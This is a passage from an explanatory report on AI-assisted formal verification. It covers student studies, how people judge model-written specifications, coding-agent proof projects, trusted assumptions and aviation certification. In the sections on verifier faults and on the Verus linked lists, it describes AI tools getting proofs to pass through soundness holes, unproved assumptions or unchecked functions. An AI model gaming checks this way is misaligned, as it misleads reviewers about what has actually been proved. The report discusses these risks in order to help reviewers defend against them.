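The type of task explains some of the difference. The B students had to write specifications, the task on which GPT-4.1 helped the Dafny students least. Implementing a method from a finished contract is more like ordinary programming, and models are trained on far more ordinary code than formal specifications.

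The models differed even more. In the benchmark published with the editor extension, GPT-4 solved 34.5% of 110 Dafny programs and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 96.4%, each with up to ten attempts and access to Dafny's error messages. The B students used GPT-4 or a weaker model, so their results are poor evidence of what students could do with a model from 2026.

Feedback from a verifier helps too, but only if the model can use it. GPT-4 solved 29.1% of the programs in five independent attempts without error messages, and 30.9% in five attempts with them. For Claude Opus 4.5, error messages raised the rate from 51.8% to 90.0%. Because the B study did not grade proofs of the invariants, students could hand in a plausible specification that no proof had tested. But even with a verifier, GPT-4 might not have corrected many of its mistakes.

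The Lean experiment by Collins and colleagues, in which AI also helped, fits this pattern, since Lean checked every proof. But none of these experiments varied only the model or only the verifier, so they can't show how much each contributed.

### When people trust the answer

Of the 14 Dafny students, seven said they trusted GPT-4.1's answers and seven said they didn't. Three of those who trusted it said its code was accurate, and two said Dafny made it easy to check. One felt so uncomfortable with Dafny that they concluded, "I have to trust". Of those who didn't trust it, four mentioned syntax errors and two said it was overconfident when wrong.

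Students' trust in the model did not always match their results. The student who went from zero to 19 points distrusted the model and had little confidence in the solution, perhaps because it had not passed verification. Another student, who was tired and got working code quickly, "strongly" trusted the model.

In the B study, students who trusted ChatGPT less produced better specifications. Distrust may have made them check its answers more carefully, but better students may also have trusted it less because they noticed more of its mistakes.

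Relying on Dafny to check an answer is reasonable when someone else has written the contract, as for half of the methods in the experiment. If the model also writes the contract, its program can pass verification against a weak specification, and the user has to notice what the specification leaves out. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge such specifications. Eighty-six Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten postconditions that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for short functions. A postcondition counted as correct if it never rejected a right answer.

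Participants recognized 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Neither programming experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted who would do better. Participants took 123 seconds on average to identify an incorrect postcondition and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake.

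The largest gap was for a function that returns the sorted common elements of two lists, without duplicates. The incorrect postcondition required the result to keep duplicates from the first list. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it required [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw it realized it was wrong.

A verifier would have caught that error, because the proof would fail even though the function is correct. The postcondition that the study counted as correct is more worrying for verification, and 92% of the participants who saw it called it correct. It requires only that every returned element be in both lists and that the result be sorted without duplicates, so an empty list always satisfies it. An empty list also always satisfied the Dafny specification that expert reviewers had mistakenly labelled strong.

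Kaufman and colleagues also asked people to rate how fully each postcondition described the function. They compared these ratings with a measure of how many faulty programs each correct postcondition would detect. The correlation was weak, at 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. People therefore have some sense of which specifications are stronger, but it is far too weak to rely on in a review.

Explanations in English did not help overall. When the comment left out part of what the postcondition required, participants were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% without a comment, and they were more confident. This is a problem for AI-assisted tools because they often explain their output, and a fluent explanation may make a reviewer less likely to look for gaps. Working through examples seems more promising. When ten other developers thought aloud during the same kind of task, they usually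 tested their doubts with an example that the postcondition should have accepted but didn't.

### Expertise and coding agents

Brugger and colleagues analysed interviews with 29 verification practitioners. Nineteen said that verification demands a lot of expertise and that this holds back its adoption, and twelve mentioned the steep learning curve. Nine said that verification requires a different way of thinking from ordinary programming, so experienced programmers can't rely entirely on what they already know.

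Coding agents now do much of the work that used to require this expertise. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) used an agent with Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that share memory. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules without human help. People had already written the lemma statements, so the result is mainly about finding proofs.

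In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) describe what people still had to do in a larger project. They used Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 published algorithms, mostly graph algorithms. Some of the proofs had stalled for weeks, but many took between a few hours and a few days. The longest finished proof is almost 10,000 lines long.

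For each algorithm, the agent first writes pseudocode and a contract, and a person reviews both. Once the person approves them, the tool locks the contract. It also locks every definition the contract uses, because weakening a definition would weaken the contract without changing its text. The agent then writes the code, tests possible loop invariants on random inputs, and works on the proof until Dafny accepts the whole file.

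At first, the researchers suggested proof techniques and changed the strategy when the agent got stuck. Three of the stalled proofs moved forward only after the researchers gave the agent tools for measuring which parts took the solver the most effort. Later they mainly monitored progress but still had to step in sometimes. In an unfinished proof about dividing a graph into highly connected parts, the agent kept repeating itself without making progress. A discussion led to the idea of mapping which facts depended on which others. The agent made the map, then worked up from the simplest facts with much more success.

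Judging by this project, knowledge of Dafny's syntax and practice in writing lemmas matter much less than they used to. People still need to understand contracts and notice when an agent has stopped making progress. Knowing how large proofs are organized also helps, at least while agents sometimes get stuck. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in the proof assistant Rocq. The researchers wrote none of the proofs but guided Claude Code and reviewed its work. They rarely had to explain the reasoning to it.

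Experts wrote both reports about their own projects, and none of them measured how long the same work would have taken without an agent. Wesselink and colleagues also chose well-known algorithms, which the models had probably seen during training. A programmer with little experience of verification might get very different results, especially when reviewing the contract.

No published experiment seems to have compared professional developers verifying programs with and without a coding agent. The professionals in the study by Kaufman and colleagues used neither an agent nor a verifier. *Professional Software Developers Don’t Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports on observations of 13 experienced developers using agents on their own projects, but it covers software development in general. For now, the claim that agents make professionals better at verification rests on case reports and experiments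 with students who used older tools.

### Learning to verify with an AI at hand

If people still have to judge contracts, they have to learn how, and it is unclear whether they can do so while a model does most of the writing. The Dafny experiment weakly suggests that relying on models may interfere with learning. Seven of the 14 students said they used a model rarely or sometimes when working on Dafny exercises, and four of them scored above 10 without AI. The other seven said they used one most times or every time, and only one of them scored above 10, with the lowest of the five scores above that mark. But students who find Dafny difficult have more reason to ask for help, so the difference doesn't show that using models hindered their learning.

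Carreira and colleagues mention another formal methods course in which 64 students had free access to ChatGPT but sent it only 293 prompts in a semester. In a survey, 57% feared that relying on it too much would hinder their learning.

The evidence from ordinary programming is better. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who could use ChatGPT with 26 who could not. The ChatGPT group finished in 16 minutes on average, compared with 24 for the other group, but scored lower on a quiz about the work, both immediately and later. Right after the session, 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 85% of the other group.

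Other randomized experiments had mixed results, and the way people used the AI seems to matter. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who learned it without. Those who handed most of the work to the AI did worst. In a separate experiment with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI. Participants who asked it to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they worked alone.

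Participants chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cautions that experiments like these do not establish a lasting loss of skill. None of the experiments involved a deductive verifier, which could change the results in either direction. A failed proof might prompt students to think about what they have misunderstood, or they might just pass the error back to the model.

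Carreira and colleagues recommend exercises in which students write specifications, partly because GPT-4.1 did worse on these. That reason is now weaker for small programs, because newer models wrote preconditions and postconditions equivalent to the experts' versions 96.4% of the time in the benchmark of 110 Dafny programs. Teachers could instead give students a contract that passes verification and ask what is wrong with it. For the queue, they could leave out `ensures buffer == old(buffer)` and have students find a caller that can't be verified without it.

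## What a finished proof leaves unproved in safety-critical code

Suppose a team has reviewed the contract of `withdraw` and its proof passes. The team still relies on trusted assumptions, which the verifier accepts without proof, and on tools and hardware that may be faulty. In software for an aircraft or a chemical plant, a mistake in any of these can do serious harm, so certification rules require somebody to justify them.

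### Libraries, translators and machines

Most verified programs call libraries that nobody has verified. The developer writes a contract for the library, and the verifier takes it on trust. For example, a payment terminal written in Dafny might ask the customer for an amount through such a library:

```dafny
method {:extern} {:axiom} ReadAmount() returns (cents: int)
  ensures 0 <= cents
```

The two attributes mean that the code is elsewhere and Dafny should assume its contract. A caller can check that the amount does not exceed the balance before passing it to `withdraw`. Dafny proves the other half of the precondition, `0 <= amount`, from the library's contract.

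Suppose a new version of the library returns −1 when the customer cancels. The contract in the Dafny file stays the same, so every proof still passes. But cancelling a payment from a purse that holds 10 leaves 10 − (−1) = 11. A participant interviewed by Mugnier and colleagues reported a problem of this kind, in which library code changed but its assumed contract did not. A run-time check for negative amounts would catch the error, although the proof makes that check look unnecessary.

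A proof about a Dafny program also doesn't rule out errors that Dafny may introduce when it translates the program into a language such as Java. The same interviews include a case in which a proved routine failed its tests because the generated code was wrong.

Some projects translate in the opposite direction, from the real program into a language for proofs. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes an attempt to verify part of the Linux kernel in Lean. The translator, Aeneas, could not handle a union, an area of memory that a program can read as several types. The engineers replaced it with an array of 40 bytes and functions that read at fixed positions. The proof therefore covers a substitute for the kernel code. The engineers also added checks that compare every size and position with those in the real kernel structures each time the code compiles.

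A team can avoid trusting the compiler by proving properties of the compiled program, but then it needs a mathematical model of the processor. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents did this for xv6, a small operating-system kernel. It reports 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the widely used RISC-V processor model on which the proof depended. A wrong model can make a proof worthless, just as a wrong library contract can, because the theorem then describes a processor that differs from the real one.

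### Faults in the verifier

Verifiers are large programs, and their developers have seldom verified them. In *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers*, Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman (2026) tested several by fuzzing, that is, running them on large numbers of randomly generated inputs. Each input was a program, sometimes with a contract. Their main target was VerCors, a verifier for concurrent programs in languages such as Java and C++.

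One fuzzer, which had no grammar and favoured inputs that reached new parts of VerCors's code, found no bugs because the parser rejected nearly everything. Inputs generated from the language's grammar got further. VerCors crashed on an empty list of named constants and on annotations in places where the grammar should not have allowed them. Its C++ version could not parse names containing only the letters u and l, a fault that a reviewer or an ordinary test would be unlikely to notice. The researchers also found three faults in VeriFast, two of them new, and a known fault in Viper, the system on which VerCors is built. They found none in Dafny, which other researchers had already tested heavily.

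These faults are mostly a nuisance, because when a verifier crashes, the user knows there is no proof. The dangerous fault is unsoundness, where the verifier accepts a false statement, and the study did not test for it. XDsmith tests Dafny for unsoundness by generating programs whose correct verification result is known in advance. Two other tools test Dafny's code generation by translating a program into several languages and comparing how the versions behave.

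Proof assistants reduce the risk of unsoundness by passing every finished proof to a small checker, called the kernel. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that this makes language models well suited to writing proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. The argument is good as long as the proof goes through the checker alone.

A Lean proof may run compiled code and trust the answer, which is faster than having the kernel evaluate every step. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a case where the two methods disagreed. For the same piece of text, Lean's ordinary evaluator returned an empty string and the compiled code returned a non-empty one. Combining the results gives a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory fault about three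 hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

A person is unlikely to stumble on that proof, but an AI tool that tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever passes is more likely to find such a hole, even without any intention to cheat.

A program with a sound proof can also depend on faulty code. Ten AI agents wrote and verified a version of the compression library zlib in Lean. *who watches the watchers* describes how fuzzing this program exposed a heap overflow, an error in which a program writes outside the memory reserved for it. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The proofs did not cover the runtime.

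### What certification asks for

Aviation authorities, including the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that airborne software is fit for use. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. For each level it lists objectives, such as showing that the requirements are accurate and that the code meets them.

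A supplement, DO-333, sets out how formal proof can meet some of these objectives in place of reviews or tests. The company applying for approval has to use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, justify that its method is sound, and describe and justify every assumption. An assumed contract like the one for `ReadAmount` would therefore need its own evidence. If the company wants a proof about the source code to replace tests of the executable, it would also need evidence for the step from source to executable code. Some tests on the actual hardware are necessary in any case.

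Another document, DO-330, covers the tools. A company has to qualify a tool if the tool replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. Qualification has five levels, and the first is the strictest. For level A software, a code generator needs the first level because it could put an error into the aircraft's software. A verifier could only fail to detect an error, so it needs the fifth level, or the fourth if the company also uses its results to justify dropping other work.

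These rules suggest that a company need not qualify a language model that writes proofs, as long as a qualified verifier checks everything the model writes. People still have to review any contract the model writes, as they would any other requirement, and at level A many reviews must involve somebody other than the author. DO-178C, which dates from 2011, does not settle whether a second language model could fill that role.

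Industrial plants often follow IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. It does not require formal proof at any of its four safety integrity levels, but recommends it at the second and third and highly recommends it at the fourth, where a company that leaves it out has to explain why. Autexier observes that formal methods take so much effort that companies have used them only where such a standard requires them or where failure would be extremely expensive. IEC 61508 also treats tools differently according to whether they can introduce an error or only miss one.

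In both industries, the company has to justify the specification and the assumptions, and the authority or an independent assessor examines its case. Much of that case is about things outside the code. Suppose a program must close a valve whenever the pressure reading exceeds 10 bar, and a verifier proves that it always does. If the sensor is stuck at 8 bar while the real pressure is 12, the program behaves as proved, but the valve stays open. An engineer has to show that the sensor is reliable enough, or add a second one.

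The FAA and EASA published guidance on AI in 2024, but it deals mainly with machine-learning systems that perform aviation tasks themselves. It is unclear whether any regulator has since taken a position on specifications or proofs written by an AI model. If none has, an applicant would have to argue from the existing rules.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

AI has made it practical to prove some properties of software that nobody would have verified by hand. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an October 2026 project with Theorem, a formal methods company. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

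The specifications came from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test for a C version of the purse might look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    struct purse p = { .balance = 10 };
    int amount;
    if (size < sizeof amount) return 0;
    memcpy(&amount, data, sizeof amount);
    if (0 <= amount && amount <= p.balance)
        withdraw(&p, amount);
    assert(p.balance >= 0);
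    return 0;
}
```

The function turns the input into an amount, withdraws that amount if the purse holds enough, and checks the class invariant. A fuzzer calls the function with random inputs one at a time, whereas a proof covers every possible input.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The work took a few weeks.

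The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). For one program, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for 18,000 processor instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. That is too much for anyone to read, but reading it is unnecessary if the checker is sound. People still had to decide which property was worth proving and which model of the computer to trust.

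Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, and wrote fixes for them. If a program needed a fix, the proof applies to the repaired code, so users of the old version get no guarantee. Claude failed on some programs, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes. It has invited others to check the results. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on specifying a program's environment, already acknowledges the public proofs.

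The safety guarantee applies only to 239 entry points, so a program that calls a library in some other way may still crash. The fuzz test above always starts with a balance of 10, so a proof about it would not cover a purse that holds 20. The computer model is also simplified to a RISC-V processor running one thread, with a fixed amount of memory and an idealized Linux.

Most people run these libraries on other processors, as Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge, and combine them with a different standard C library when the program starts. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder this common case is to verify. On the x86 processor in question, the usual C library compares two pieces of text with 316 highly optimized instructions, while the simpler library used in Anthropic's project needs 14.

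Leip's team proved a security property for one complete x86 program, from start to exit. The proof assumes one specific type of processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference with the program. It also allows the program to crash before its main function begins. The theorem is still useful, but anyone who relies on it has to check that these assumptions hold on their own computer.

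### No crashes is not the same as correct

The faulty `withdraw` that always empties the purse would pass the fuzz test above, and the no-crash property would be provable, because the assertion only rules out a negative balance. The tester could catch this fault by adding `assert(p.balance == 10 - amount)` after the withdrawal. The value of such a proof therefore depends on the assertions in the fuzz test, and many fuzz tests have none about the result.

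This matters for security too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a login function that accepts any password has a serious logic bug but can run without crashing.

Some recent projects have proved more than the absence of crashes. In the same work with Theorem, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to the published standard for its data format. For xv6, the agents proved that an application running on the kernel behaves as specified. The proof took 1.6 million lines for 8,725 instructions, or about 183 lines per instruction. The kernel does many things at once, which makes any proof harder, so the stronger theorem probably accounts for only part of the difference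 from 33 lines per instruction.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind verified the code behind the Signal messaging protocol (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026). Their agents proved, for example, that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. A person guided the agent that wrote the specification, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

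None of this is safety certification. A manufacturer using one of the 123 libraries in an aircraft would still need requirements for what the library should do, evidence that the code meets them, and tests on the aircraft's own hardware. The no-crash theorem could support part of the safety case if the manufacturer could justify the theorem's model of the computer.

### Fewer assumptions in linked lists

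Antoneac and colleagues studied trusted assumptions more directly in September 2026, using the doubly linked lists in Verus described earlier. Their first proof, written by hand, contained nine `assume` statements and three axioms (lemmas that Verus accepts without a proof). Most of the assumptions were that every element could still be reached after a change to the list, which is much of what one would want to prove about a linked list.

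The researchers then asked Claude for a complete specification of all eight list operations. The first version needed 75 `assume` statements. Claude removed 17 by stating explicitly that the list has no cycles and proving five new lemmas. It removed another 44, mainly by recording facts about intermediate states before the solver lost them, and three more by supplying concrete values. The remaining eleven all concerned the link between the list as a chain of references and the list as a mathematical sequence, and neither Claude nor the researchers' lemmas could establish that link.

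Verus reported 45 verified functions and no errors for this last version, despite the 11 assumptions. A reader who saw only that result would think the proof was complete.

The set of instructions that Antoneac and colleagues later wrote for AI agents produced very different results from run to run:

| List | Model | `assume` statements | Axioms | What remained unproved or unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
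| Array-based | Codex 5.2 | 46 | 0 | Some operations that change the list rely on assumptions |
| Array-based | Claude 4.8, first run | 0 | 0 | Nothing assumed, but the contracts say little about order |
| Array-based | Claude 4.8, second run | 0 | 0 | Nothing assumed, and the contracts specify the exact order |
| Array-based | Claude 4.6 | 18 | 1 | Verus never checks the function that links two elements |
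| Rust's standard list | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | Most or all operations that change the list are unchecked |
| SlotMap | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | Most or all operations that change the list are unchecked |

The last two rows have no `assume` statements, yet they prove less about the code than the run with 46. Claude had marked functions as `external_body`, which makes Verus accept a contract without looking at the code below it. The same marker would let the purse-emptying method through with a perfect contract:

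```rust
#[verifier::external_body]
fn withdraw(&mut self, amount: u32)
    requires amount <= old(self).balance,
    ensures self.balance == old(self).balance - amount,
{
    self.balance = 0;
}
```

The marker was justified in those two cases because the lists depended on library code that Verus could not fully verify, and the agent had instructions to switch to assumed contracts there and document them. The table shows that counting one kind of assumption is a poor way to compare proofs. It covers six runs with several models and different lists, so it can't show which model is most careful.

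### How a reviewer can list the assumptions

Tools can produce part of the list. Dafny's `audit` command reports assumptions and unverified code. In Lean, `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and Rocq has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`. KeY marks a proof as incomplete if it uses contracts that still need proving. For Verus, a reviewer can search the program and any files it imports for `assume`, `admit` and `external_body`.

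The Lean command also guards against the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, since a proof that trusts compiled code normally depends on an extra axiom. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presents a genuine formal proof, written by AI agents, that uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the proof's statement matched the one in Lean's mathematical library, which rules out a proof of an easier statement with the same name.

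Axioms are only part of what a reviewer needs to know about a program. A practical review could go like this:

1. Run the verifier again on a clean copy, with settings that the AI tool cannot change.
2. List the axioms, assumed contracts and unchecked functions, using the tool's own command where there is one.
3. Compare the contracts, and every definition they use, with the version that people approved.
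4. Write down what the source files leave out, such as the compiler, the solver, the processor, the operating system and the exact version of each library.
5. For each entry, record the evidence for it and what would reveal that it had stopped being true.

For `ReadAmount`, the last step might be to record the library's version number, a test of what happens when the customer cancels, and the run-time check for negative amounts. Upgrading the library would then prompt somebody to recheck the contract.

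AI tools can make the list longer, as the Codex run did, because the easiest way to get past a difficult step is to assume it. They can also shorten it by proving tedious lemmas that a person might skip. Verifying compiled code removes the compiler from the list but adds a processor model, which may be large. However, many proofs can share one model, so when one team finds a fault in it, all the others benefit.

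The share that people have to check can be very small. In the Signal project, 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor rules, or 0.4%. At 100 lines an hour, reading those would still take one reviewer 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks.

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the trusted definitions for a cryptographic proof was harder than producing the proofs, which Claude did with little help. Placing each English theorem beside its Lean version made the review much easier. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, but the Verus runs and the Signal project support the same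 conclusion.
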